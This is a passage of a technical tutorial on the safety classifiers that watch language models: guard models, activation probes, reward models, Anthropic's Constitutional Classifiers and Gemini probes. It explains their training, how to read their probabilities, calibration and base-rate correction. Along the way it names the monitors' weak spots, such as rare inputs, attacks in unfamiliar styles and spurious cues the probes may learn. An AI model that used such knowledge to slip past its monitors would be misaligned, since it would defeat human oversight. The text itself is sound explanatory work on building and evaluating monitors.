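# Interpreting small neural network classifiers used as safety monitors and reward models

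## Classifiers used as monitors and as reward models

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each class the input might belong to, such as harmful or harmless. A spam filter is a familiar example. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, use classifiers for safety in two ways. A monitor scores the text that passes between users and the language model, and a high score triggers a refusal or a closer check. A reward model scores the language model's answers during training, and these scores are used to make high-scoring answers more likely.

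In both jobs the classifier is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (its weights) that a computer tunes on examples. Nobody writes the decision rule by hand, so there is no written rule to look up afterwards. One way to recover a rule is to rewrite the trained network in a form a person can read, either as a set of probabilities that combine into a verdict or as a set of yes-or-no questions that lead to one. How well either approach works depends a good deal on what the classifier computes and what it takes as input.

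### From an input to a decision

Suppose a toy monitor takes two numbers as its input: $x_1$, the number of toxic chemicals that a message names, and $x_2$, the number of times the message mentions schoolwork. For a message with $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, a very small network might compute

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = 2, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 2x_2) = 0, \qquad z = 1.5\,h_1 - 2\,h_2 - 1 = 2.$$

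The hidden units $h_1$ and $h_2$ each take a weighted sum of the inputs and pass it through ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weighted sum for $h_2$ is −1, so its output is 0. The logit $z$ is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. Larger networks have several hidden layers, often with thousands of units in each.

The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps the logit to a number between 0 and 1. Here $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, which under suitable conditions estimates the probability that the message is harmful. Taking the log-odds, $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 2$, recovers the logit, so the sigmoid loses no information.

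To turn a score into a decision, the operator picks a threshold $\tau$, and the system acts only on scores above it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives this rule for Google DeepMind's monitors. The toy monitor flags the message with $\tau = 0.5$ and lets it through with $\tau = 0.9$. Raising the threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

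The weights come from training. The trainer collects examples with labels, $y = 1$ for harmful and $y = 0$ for harmless, and measures the network's error on each with the cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big],$$

where $p$ is the sigmoid output. If the message above really is harmful, the loss is about 0.13. If it is harmless, the loss is about 2.13, so confident mistakes cost far more than confident correct answers gain. The slope of the loss with respect to the logit is simply $p - y$, and an optimiser uses it to nudge every weight in the direction that lowers the loss, over many thousands of examples.

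A linear classifier has no hidden units, so its logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Each input therefore makes a separate contribution that can be listed. With hidden units, the effect of one input depends on which units the other inputs have activated.

### Guard models and probes

Monitors for language models come in two kinds, which differ in their input. One kind, the guard model, takes text. It is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower task) to judge whether a prompt or an answer is unsafe. Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma are public examples. A guard model has to process the whole conversation again, which takes extra computation for every message, including the great majority that are harmless.

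A probe takes activations, the numbers that the monitored model computes in its inner layers while it processes text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces several thousand activations per token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on all the layers of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate language model with 4 billion parameters.

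*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) points out that a probe adds almost no computation only when the text has already gone through the monitored model and the operator has kept the activations. To score any other text, someone must first run the model on it. A probe is also specific to one version of one model. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) contrasts probes with guard models on this point, because further training of the monitored model can change the activations that a probe reads while the probe's own weights stay fixed.

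Where the condition holds, probes perform well for the amount of computation they add. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compares four probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with two text monitors of 7 and 4 billion parameters. It reports that the probes achieved competitive detection with much less added computation. The comparison was a little uneven because the probes had training data for the task, while the smaller text monitor was not fine-tuned for it.

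Whether a classifier counts as small depends on the comparison. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a six-layer probe on the final-layer activations of LLaMA-3.1-8B. They give its size as 12.6 million parameters, or 0.16% of the base model, although the layer sizes in the paper add up to about 13.9 million, still under 0.2%. The probe is much smaller than the guard models in the paper's comparison, most of which have 7 or 8 billion parameters. It is still very large for a person trying to interpret its weights, since the first layer alone has more than 8 million of them. A linear probe on the same activations would have only 4,097 parameters.

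### The price of a cheap monitor

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much detection a developer loses by choosing a cheaper monitor. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they trained a range of classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half seeking information about biological weapons and half harmless. They compared these with separate classifiers that cost 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the monitored model. They scored every classifier by its detection rate at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range that matters when nearly all traffic is harmless.

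| Monitor | Added cost (% of monitored model) | Detection, compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.1 (illustrative) | below the 0.6% classifier |
| Linear probe, moving average | 0.1 (illustrative) | between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Linear probe after an added question | 3 | about the same as the moving average |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25 (illustrative) | about level with the 25% classifier |

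Anthropic kept the architecture of its models confidential, so the figures marked as illustrative show only orders of magnitude. The study covered only prompts and used a fixed set of them for testing. It recommends testing against people who are trying to beat these particular monitors before anyone takes the detection figures at face value.

The probes in the first two rows of the table get their weights from the same training procedure and differ only in how they score a new prompt. The averaging probe scores the mean of the activations over the whole prompt. The moving-average probe scores each token separately, keeps a running value that is half the current token's score plus half the previous running value, and reports the highest value it reaches. Suppose that in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, three consecutive tokens score 1 and all the others score 0. The running value rises to 0.5, 0.75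 and then 0.875, which becomes the prompt's score. In a plain average, those three tokens would carry 0.3% of the weight. The averaging probe performed worse than the smallest classifier, while the moving-average probe performed better than a classifier more than three times that size. An explanation of the weights alone would therefore leave out a step on which much of the monitor's performance depends.

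Two monitors can run in sequence, with a small first stage that examines everything and passes a fraction $f$ of harmless traffic to a larger second stage. The total compute is then the first stage's compute plus $f$ times what the second stage would use on everything. If the second stage is a classifier as large as the monitored model, the first is a probe that uses 0.1% as much compute, and $f$ is 5%, the pair uses 5.1% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that such pairs could cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance.

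### Constitutional Classifiers++

The 2026 system that grew out of this work is named after its "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives college chemistry homework as an example of what is permitted and the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals as an example of what is forbidden. A language model uses the rules to generate synthetic examples for training the classifiers. A reader can inspect the constitution, but it describes the training data, and the trained network may have learned something else.

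Its classifiers score the answer together with the prompt while the model is still writing, so the system can stop a harmful answer halfway. This makes training awkward because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe must produce a score at every token. If two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary cross-entropy would push the score for that paragraph towards 0.5. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues made two changes to deal with this.

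They first smooth the logits. During training the probe's logit at each position is the mean over the last 16 tokens, $\bar z_t$, so one stray token with a high value cannot set off an alarm by itself. In use, a moving average replaces the 16-token window because it needs less memory. They then weight the loss at each position by a softmax, a function that exponentiates a list of numbers and rescales the results to add up to 1:

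$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

In this formula $\tau$ is a "temperature" that sets how sharply the weights concentrate, not the decision threshold. The researchers set it to 1. For an exchange with just two positions, whose smoothed logits are −3 and +2, the weights are about 0.007 and 0.993. If the exchange is harmful, the low score on its innocent opening adds almost nothing to the loss. If the exchange is harmless, the false alarm at +2 accounts for nearly all of the loss. In the team's tests, probes trained with both changes did better than probes with either one alone, and probes with neither did worst. However, a probe trained with both changes no longer minimises plain cross-entropy, so the standard grounds for treating its output as a probability do not apply without further argument.

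In the finished system a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores all traffic. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller language model. The final score combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

A probe logit of +1 and a classifier logit of −3 give a weighted average of −0.8, so the larger model can cancel a weak alarm from the probe. Averaging helps because the two make different mistakes. On a set of recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

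Over a month of production traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic ran it in "shadow", meaning alongside the live service. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compare four designs:

| Design | Computation (earlier design = 100) | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073 |
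| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two stages, both language models | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe first, then probe and language model together | 3.5 | 0.050 |

The fortyfold saving in the paper's abstract is the drop from 150 to 3.5, a comparison with the design in the table that uses the most compute. Anthropic says the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, down from 23.7% for the first generation. Anthropic also claims an 87% drop in refusals, measured from the 0.38% it published for the original system. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third, and two of the designs that use more compute refused less than the final one. The case for the probe therefore rests mostly on its lower compute use and its resistance to attack. More than 1,700 hours of paid attempts to break the final system found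 one serious vulnerability, the lowest rate among the four designs.

Anthropic is no longer the only company that uses probes in this role. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring.

### Reward models

The final layer of a reward model is much like a linear probe. To build the model, a developer takes a language model and replaces its final layer, which predicts the next token, with a score head. The score head is commonly a single weighted sum that turns the activations at the last token of an answer into one number. Each training example contains a prompt, two answers to it, and a record of which answer a person or another model preferred. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the other, using a cross-entropy loss on the difference between the two scores.

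A trained reward model scores thousands of new answers while another language model learns from the scores. Training uses no threshold, so every difference in score can influence what that model learns. A strange rule in a monitor produces wrong refusals and misses, which an operator can at least count, but with a reward model, the model in training can learn the resulting preference, and the cause is then harder to trace.

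The score head may have only a few thousand weights, but calling the reward model small would be misleading. Training normally adjusts the underlying language model too, so part of what the reward model learns about scoring is stored in the billions of weights below the head. A probe is trained on the activations of a model whose weights stay fixed. In both cases, the last step is easy to write out, but it is hard to say what its input activations represent.

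### Three tests for a readable version

A decomposition is any rewriting of a classifier as separate parts that a person can inspect. It has to pass three tests to be useful.

A rewriting of the network must be faithful, giving the same output as the network for the same input. Some rewritings are exact and others only approximate. For approximate ones, researchers report fidelity, the share of cases in which the rewriting and the network agree. Fidelity can make a rewriting look better than it is. If a monitor flags 0.05% of traffic, a rule that never flags anything agrees with it in 99.95% of cases but explains none of the flags.

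It must also be short enough to read. There is no fixed limit, but an auditor can work through twenty rules in an afternoon, while the 188,416 weights of a linear probe on 46 layers of 4,096 activations are too many to work through.

Its terms must also be meaningful to the reader, who should be able to tell from a message whether a given term applies. "Names a toxic chemical" meets this requirement, but "activation 305 is above 0.6" does not unless someone has established what activation 305 responds to.

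These demands pull against one another. Imagine a probe that uses only two activations, $a_{18}$ and $a_{305}$, and two attempts to write down what it does:

> logit = 0.7 · $a_{18}$ − 1.2 · $a_{305}$ + 0.4
>
> Flag the message if it asks how to make a toxic chemical.

The top line is short and, because it is the probe itself, perfectly faithful. But a reader can't tell from it whether the probe responds to danger or only to the vocabulary of chemistry. The bottom line is just as short, and anyone can understand it. But if the probe also flags a pharmacist's question about drug interactions, the bottom line describes the probe incorrectly and can't explain the very message someone would want explained.

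## Why a classifier's output estimates a probability

The toy monitor scored a message with three chemicals and one mention of schoolwork at 0.88, although its training labels were all 0 or 1. Minimising the average loss on such labels moves the output towards the share of messages with the same input that are labelled "harmful". If the output reaches that share, a score of 0.88 means that about 88 of every 100 messages with these two counts are labelled "harmful".

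### Bayes' rule

That share is the posterior probability of the class "harmful" given the input. Bayes' rule expresses it through three other quantities:

$$P(C\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid C)\,P(C)}{p(x)}.$$

Here $P(C)$ is the base rate, or prior probability, of the class. The likelihood, $p(x\mid C)$, is how often the input $x$ occurs within the class, and $p(x)$ is how often it occurs overall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and 60 of the harmful ones and 90 of the harmless ones name a toxic chemical. For a message that names one, the posterior is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.15 = 0.4. Counting gives the same answer, since 60 of the 150 messages that name a chemical are harmful.

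Traditional statistical classifiers estimate the likelihood and the base rate separately, usually by fitting a standard curve to each class, and then multiply them. Richard and Lippmann (1991) point out in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* that a neural network estimates the posterior directly. Inspecting the network will therefore show only the combined effect of the likelihood and base rate on the output, not a separate value for each.

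### Why the loss is lowest at the posterior

*On Loss Functions Which Minimize to Conditional Expected Values and Posterior Probabilities* (Miller, Goodman and Smyth, 1993) gives a medical example in which 100 patients have the same symptom and 90 of them have the disease. The symptom is the only input, so the model must give every patient the same output $p$. If the loss is the squared difference between output and label, the average loss is $0.9(1-p)^2 + 0.1p^2$. This is 0.10 for an output of 1 and 0.25 for an output of 0.5. It is lowest, at 0.09, when $p = 0.9$, which is the share of patients with the disease.

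For the general case, write $q$ for the posterior probability that the label is 1 at some input. The expected squared error at that input is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $q(1-q)$ is the variance of the label at this input, and no choice of output can reduce it. The other term is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise. Since the same holds at every input, a network that can set its output freely at each one gets the lowest average loss by matching the posterior everywhere.

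Richard and Lippmann prove this for any number of classes. Their network has one output $y_i$ per class, and the target $d_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The average of $d_i$ at a given input is then the posterior of class $i$, because $d_i$ equals 1 exactly when the input belongs to that class. Adding and subtracting the square of this average splits the total loss into two sums:

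$$\sum_i E\big[(y_i(x) - P(C_i\mid x))^2\big] + \sum_i E\big[\mathrm{var}(d_i\mid x)\big].$$

Training can change only the sum on the left, which vanishes when every output equals its posterior.

Monitors generally use cross-entropy, for which the expected loss at an input is $-q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is

$$\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)},$$

which is negative when $p$ is below $q$ and positive when $p$ is above it, so the only minimum is again at $p = q$. For the hundred patients, the average loss is about 0.33 at an output of 0.9, 0.47 at 0.99 and 0.69 at 0.5.

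Networks with more than two classes now usually end in a softmax, so their outputs add up to 1. Xie (2025), in *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network*, a tutorial, adds a proof for this case. Write $P_i$ for the posterior of class $i$ and $p_i$ for the output. Then

$$-\sum_i P_i \ln p_i = -\sum_i P_i \ln P_i + \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{p_i}.$$

The first sum on the right does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets are the same (Gibbs' inequality).

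Richard and Lippmann trace the squared-error result for two classes to a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart. They also list several later derivations, including papers by Bourlard and Wellekens, White, and Gish. For cross-entropy, they cite a 1990 proof by Hampshire and Perlmutter.

Miller and colleagues worked out which loss functions have this property. The slope of the loss must have the form $(p-y)\,G(p)$, where $y$ is the label and $G$ is positive and does not depend on $y$. For squared error $G$ is 2, and for cross-entropy it is $1/(p(1-p))$. The fourth power of the error does not have this form, and in the example of the hundred patients it would give an output of about 0.68 instead of 0.9. Later writers call a loss "proper" if the true probability minimises it.

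An output of 0.4 can be exactly right when harmful and harmless messages give the network the same input, so a score in the middle of the range doesn't necessarily mean that training is unfinished. Bishop (1996), in the handbook chapter *Neural Networks*, warns against giving a network extra training on the examples whose outputs miss their targets. That changes the mix of examples and moves the outputs away from the posterior.

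### Four premises

The proof averages over every input that could occur, but training uses a finite sample. A long message probably appears in the training set only once, with a single label. The output that minimises the training loss on that message is its label, 0 or 1, even if half of all similar messages have the opposite label. A flexible network can come close to fitting every example, and its outputs are then far closer to 0 or 1 than the data justify. More data helps because similar inputs with different labels push the network towards outputs between 0 and 1.

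The network must also be flexible enough to represent the posterior. Miller and colleagues show that a network without this flexibility still learns the best approximation it can produce, as measured by the loss function, but this can be far from the posterior. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with one input and two equally common classes. Class 0 is spread evenly from −3 to 1, and class 1 from −1 to 3. The true posterior of class 1 is 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, where the classes overlap, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression, a linear classifier with a sigmoid output, can only produce a smooth S-curve. The best such curve multiplies $x$ by about 1.45 before applying the sigmoid, so its output at $x = 0.9$ is about 0.79 when the correct value is 0.5, and more data would not correct this error.

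A linear probe used as a safety monitor is a logistic regression on activations. If the log-odds of harm are not a linear function of those activations, the probe cannot output the posterior probability of harm, however long it trains.

Błasiok and colleagues also show that calibration requires weaker conditions than the full theorem. An output is calibrated, or very nearly so, if no smooth adjustment of the output alone would noticeably lower the loss. In their example, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition perfectly but is useless. Calibration is therefore a weaker property than equality with the posterior, and researchers have to measure whether large networks have it in practice.

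Training must also find the minimum. Linear probes have an advantage here because their cross-entropy loss is convex, as *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) notes, so an optimiser cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Networks with hidden layers have no such guarantee. In Richard and Lippmann's experiments, small changes in the step size, which controls how far each update moves the weights, noticeably affected the accuracy of the probabilities. Hidden units let a small monitor represent a complicated posterior, but they also make the best weights harder to find.

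The last premise is that the classes appear in the same proportions in the training data as in use. If a developer adds harmful examples, the share of harmful examples at each input rises, and the network learns the higher share. Even when training works correctly, the output is then the posterior for the training data rather than for the data the classifier sees in use.

### Simulations with known answers

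Nobody knows the true posterior for real messages, so nobody can check the theorem on them directly. Richard and Lippmann instead generated artificial data from distributions they chose, computed the posterior from Bayes' rule, and compared it with the outputs of trained networks. Each problem had a single number as its input. In one, three classes followed bell curves of the same width with different centres. In the other, two classes each had two humps, which alternated with those of the other class, so the posterior rose and fell several times.

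Their main network had one hidden layer of 24 units, and they trained it on 4,000 samples per class. They also tried a network built from bell-shaped units and one built from polynomials. All three followed the true posterior closely wherever at least one class was common. The class outputs also added up to nearly 1 there, although the training didn't require it.

The estimates were worst at inputs that were rare in every class. Training on squared error does little to correct a deviation at a rare input, because it affects only a handful of training examples, whereas the same deviation at a common input affects thousands. Of the three kinds of network, the standard one did best there. The polynomials became erratic, and the output of the network of bell-shaped units dropped towards zero whatever the true posterior was. This is a problem for a monitor because an attack written in a style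 missing from the training data will produce such a rare input.

Richard and Lippmann then weakened two of the premises. They cut the training data to 3,000 and then 1,000 samples per class, and separately cut the hidden layer to 12 and then 4 units. The estimates became less accurate in both experiments. The paper plots the results but gives no error figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but not a rule for how much data or how many units are enough. Switching between squared error and cross-entropy made little difference.

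Xie's tutorial repeats the exercise with current software, softmax outputs and three pairs of bell curves. The networks train on mini-batches, updating their weights once for each small group of examples.

| Centres of the two classes | Widths (standard deviations) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 1 and 1 | nearly identical to the posterior after 100 batches |
| 0 and 1 | 2 and 1 | reasonably accurate after 1,000 batches |
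| 0 and 3 | 2 and 1 | still clearly wrong after 10,000 batches |

In the first task, the log-odds of the second class are the linear function $3x - 4.5$, so even a linear classifier could represent the posterior exactly. In the other two tasks, one class has a wider distribution than the other and is more likely at both ends of the range, so the posterior crosses 0.5 twice. In the third task, the network's output reproduced the left-hand crossing but not the right-hand one.

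Xie suggests that the network had too little data on the right, and the proportion of samples there supports this. In the second task, the right-hand crossing is at about 2.9, and roughly one sample in 18 falls beyond it. In the third, it is at about 6.4, and only about one sample in 2,000 does. The two posteriors have much the same shape, but the network needs far more training data to learn it in the third task. The problem arises even with one input and two bell curves, so a probe that takes thousands of activations as input will have many regions where its output is unreliable.

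### Correcting for a different base rate

Developers of monitors deliberately violate the premise about class frequencies, because harmful requests are so rare that a training set with the natural mix would contain very few of them. The guard model in *DT-Guard* (2026) was trained on 811,897 samples, of which 55% were safe, 39% unsafe and the rest borderline. *SafeThinker* (2026) describes a classifier trained on about 11,000 samples, with 1.2 harmless examples for each harmful one. Bishop discusses the same practice in tumour screening, where a developer adds tumour images to the training set and corrects the outputs afterwards.

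The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Dividing the rule for "harmful" by the rule for "harmless" cancels $p(x)$ and leaves

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{harmful})}{p(x\mid \text{harmless})}\times\frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})}.$$

The posterior odds are a ratio of likelihoods times the odds of the base rates. Assume that harmful messages in use resemble the harmful messages in training, and likewise for harmless ones. The ratio of likelihoods then stays the same, and only the last factor changes. If $b_t$ is the share of harmful examples in training and $b$ is the share in use, then

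$$\text{corrected odds} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{b/(1-b)}{b_t/(1-b_t)}.$$

Suppose a monitor trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages outputs 0.99 for a message, and that 1 in 10,000 of the messages it sees in use is harmful. The output corresponds to odds of 99 to 1. The odds that a message is harmful are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 9,999 in use, so the corrected odds are 99 to 9,999. The corrected probability that this message is harmful is 99/10,098, or about 1%.

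An output of 0.99 under balanced training means that the input is 99 times as common among harmful messages as among harmless ones. Suppose it occurs in 9.9% of harmful messages and 0.1% of harmless ones. If a million requests contain 100 harmful messages and 999,900 harmless ones, the input appears in about 10 harmful messages and 1,000 harmless ones. So about 10 of the 1,010 messages with this input are harmful, or roughly 1%. The monitor would have to output 0.9999 for the corrected posterior to reach 50%.

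Separate pieces of evidence add up on the logit scale, so the correction subtracts the same amount from every logit, here about 9.2. It never changes which of two messages scores higher, so an operator who sets the threshold from an observed rate of alarms doesn't need it. When Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers, they set thresholds this way, making each classifier refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot traffic. The probability that an alarm is correct still depends on the base rate. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) notes that a fixed false-alarm rate produces more false alarms as harmless traffic grows, and at 0.1%, ten million harmless exchanges would produce 10,000.

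Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent formula under the assumption that only the base rate changes in the population. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, explain that this assumption is reasonable only when the developer picked training examples by class alone. Monitors rarely meet this condition. Kramár and colleagues, for instance, trained their Gemini probes partly on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for attacks, and left long prompts out of the training set. Correcting the base rate cannot fix that kind of mismatch, so the 1% in the example is only as accurate as the likelihood ratio used to compute it.

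The operator also needs to know the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They correct every output using a guess at the base rate, take the average of the corrected outputs as the next guess, and repeat until the guess stops changing. They tested this on artificial data with a network trained on 500 cases of each class. When the true share of one class was 10%, the method estimated 14.7% on average and raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% that using the true share would have given. The gain is useful at 10%, but an error of nearly five percentage points would make the estimate worthless for a class that makes up 0.01% of traffic.

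Even a natural-looking base rate can depend on choices made in collecting the data. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) trained a guard model for Taiwan on prompts of which 7.18% were unsafe, a share they describe as the natural distribution. But a language model had written nearly half of the unsafe prompts (633 of 1,302) as variants, and most of the others came from an online forum. The chatbot logs contained 21,012 unique prompts. After an automatic filter narrowed these down, annotators found 48 unsafe ones, about 0.23% of the total, though the filter may have missed some. A corrected posterior based on 7.18% would differ greatly from one based on 0.23%.

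### From a probability to a threshold

A posterior does not settle what to do with a message. That depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a false alarm costs $c_F$ and a miss costs $c_M$, flagging a message has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$ and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

$$p \ge \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}.$$

This is Elkan's optimal threshold when correct decisions incur no loss. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The message with a corrected posterior of 1% is then worth flagging, even though 99 out of 100 such messages are harmless. If a miss is only 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2% and the same message isn't worth flagging. Elkan gives the example of a bank that sensibly declines a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

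An operator can also apply the threshold to the uncorrected output. With balanced training and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a 0.1% threshold on the corrected posterior corresponds to an uncorrected output of about 0.91, and a 2% threshold to about 0.995. Both values look strict even though they correspond to policies that allow many false alarms, which is one reason uncorrected outputs are hard to interpret by eye.

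Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold differently, by minimising a weighted sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, with the heaviest weight on false alarms for ordinary traffic. This weighting can make sense even if a missed attack is worse than a wrongly flagged user, because each rate is a share of its own class and ordinary messages vastly outnumber attacks. If 1 in 10,000 messages is an attack and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the expected harm per message is about 1 × the false-alarm rate plus 0.1 × the miss rate, so the false-alarm rate should carry ten times the weight.

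Besides flagging or ignoring an input, operators can refer it for further review when the classifier is uncertain. Richard and Lippmann describe a rule that rejects an input when no class has a high enough posterior probability, so that a person can, for example, read a cheque that the machine cannot. The Gemini system uses much the same idea with two thresholds: the probe alone classifies inputs with very low or very high scores, and a language model classifies those in between. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide.

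### The label, the input and the harm

The theorem concerns the probability that an input is given a label, which can differ from the probability that the input is harmful. If the people or the language model that labelled the training data had a consistent quirk, a perfectly trained classifier reproduces it, and its outputs are still correct posteriors for those labels.

The meaning of a classifier's score can depend heavily on the labelling policy. In *TWGuard*, Chu and colleagues point out that a prompt about same-sex marriage may call for different labels in Singapore and in Taiwan. Their annotators marked a prompt as unsafe only if a filter ought to block it outright, and left merely sensitive prompts for the chatbot to handle. They dropped the cases they were unsure about. A score of 0.9 from a classifier trained on such data estimates a 90% probability that these annotators would have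 wanted the prompt blocked. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) identify the gap between the training policy and the operator's policy as one of the two main reasons safety classifiers fail in deployment. They built a wrapper that estimates when a classifier's verdict is right under the operator's policy. It caught as much as 81% of the unsafe content the classifier had missed, without any change to the classifier.

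The probability also depends on what the classifier receives as input. A toxicology student and a poisoner who send the same words get the same score, because the posterior averages over everyone who might send them. Two monitors can also give the same message different scores and both be correct. If one receives only the number of chemicals and the other receives the full text, each can output the true share of harmful labels among messages that give it the same input. A probe's posterior is conditional on activations, so the probe can separate a dangerous request from a legitimate one on the same topic only if their activations differ in a way it can use. *The Entanglement Wall* found that its main probes, with thresholds set on other data, blocked most of the harmless requests matched by topic to harmful ones.

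The theorem also doesn't show how a network arrives at its output. If a language model wrote all the harmful training examples, each one might open with the same polite phrase, which no harmless example contains. A network that detects the phrase could then give the same outputs on the whole training distribution as one that detects dangerous chemistry. Both would have the same minimal loss and estimate the posterior perfectly. Their outputs would differ only on messages that the training data do not cover, such as one that opens with the phrase but asks for a cake recipe, and the theorem does not apply to those messages.

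Bishop extends the probabilistic interpretation to hidden units, suggesting that the output of a sigmoid hidden unit can represent the probability that some feature is present in the input. The proof for the final output doesn't cover this case, because it relies on training labels and hidden units have none. The interpretation also doesn't identify the feature, which has to be determined by other means.

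## When the output is not a reliable probability

When the theorem's premises fail, a network can output 0.99 for a message whose posterior probability is far from 0.99. Researchers look for such errors by measuring calibration on large sets of labelled examples.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A two-class classifier's verdict is the class with the higher probability, and its confidence is that probability. An output of 0.03 for "harmful" is therefore a verdict of "harmless" with a confidence of 0.97. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every $p$ between 0 and 1,

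$$P(\hat y = y \mid \hat p = p) = p,$$

where $\hat y$ is the verdict, $y$ the true label and $\hat p$ the confidence. Of all the verdicts with a confidence of 0.9, in other words, 90% are correct.

A test set rarely contains many verdicts with exactly the same confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), gets round this by sorting the $N$ verdicts into $M$ equally wide bins. In each bin $B_m$ it compares the share of correct verdicts with the average confidence:

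$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

The table shows this calculation for 1,000 invented verdicts, using bins 0.2 wide. With two classes, the confidence cannot fall below 0.5, so the lower bins are empty.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
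| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 10%. This is larger than the 8-percentage-point gap between average confidence (0.874) and accuracy (0.794) because ECE counts both the underconfidence in the first bin and the overconfidence in the other two, which partly cancel in the averages.

A monitor can be accurate but poorly calibrated. Suppose half of all messages are harmful and a monitor outputs 0.52 for every harmful one and 0.48 for every harmless one. Every verdict is correct, yet the ECE is 48%. The ranking is also perfect, since every harmful message scores higher than every harmless one. Researchers often measure ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the monitor flags. AUPRC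 averages precision over all thresholds and depends only on the order of the scores. F1, another common measure, combines precision and recall at one threshold.

A low ECE can be misleading when harm is rare. Suppose a monitor scores a million messages and gives 1,000 of them an output of 0.95, but only 10 of those 1,000 are harmful. If only these 1,000 messages trigger alarms, 99% of the alarms are false. The gap between the output and the actual rate of harm in that bin is 0.94, but the bin holds just 0.1% of the messages. It therefore adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the ECE, which can stay close to zero.

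### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

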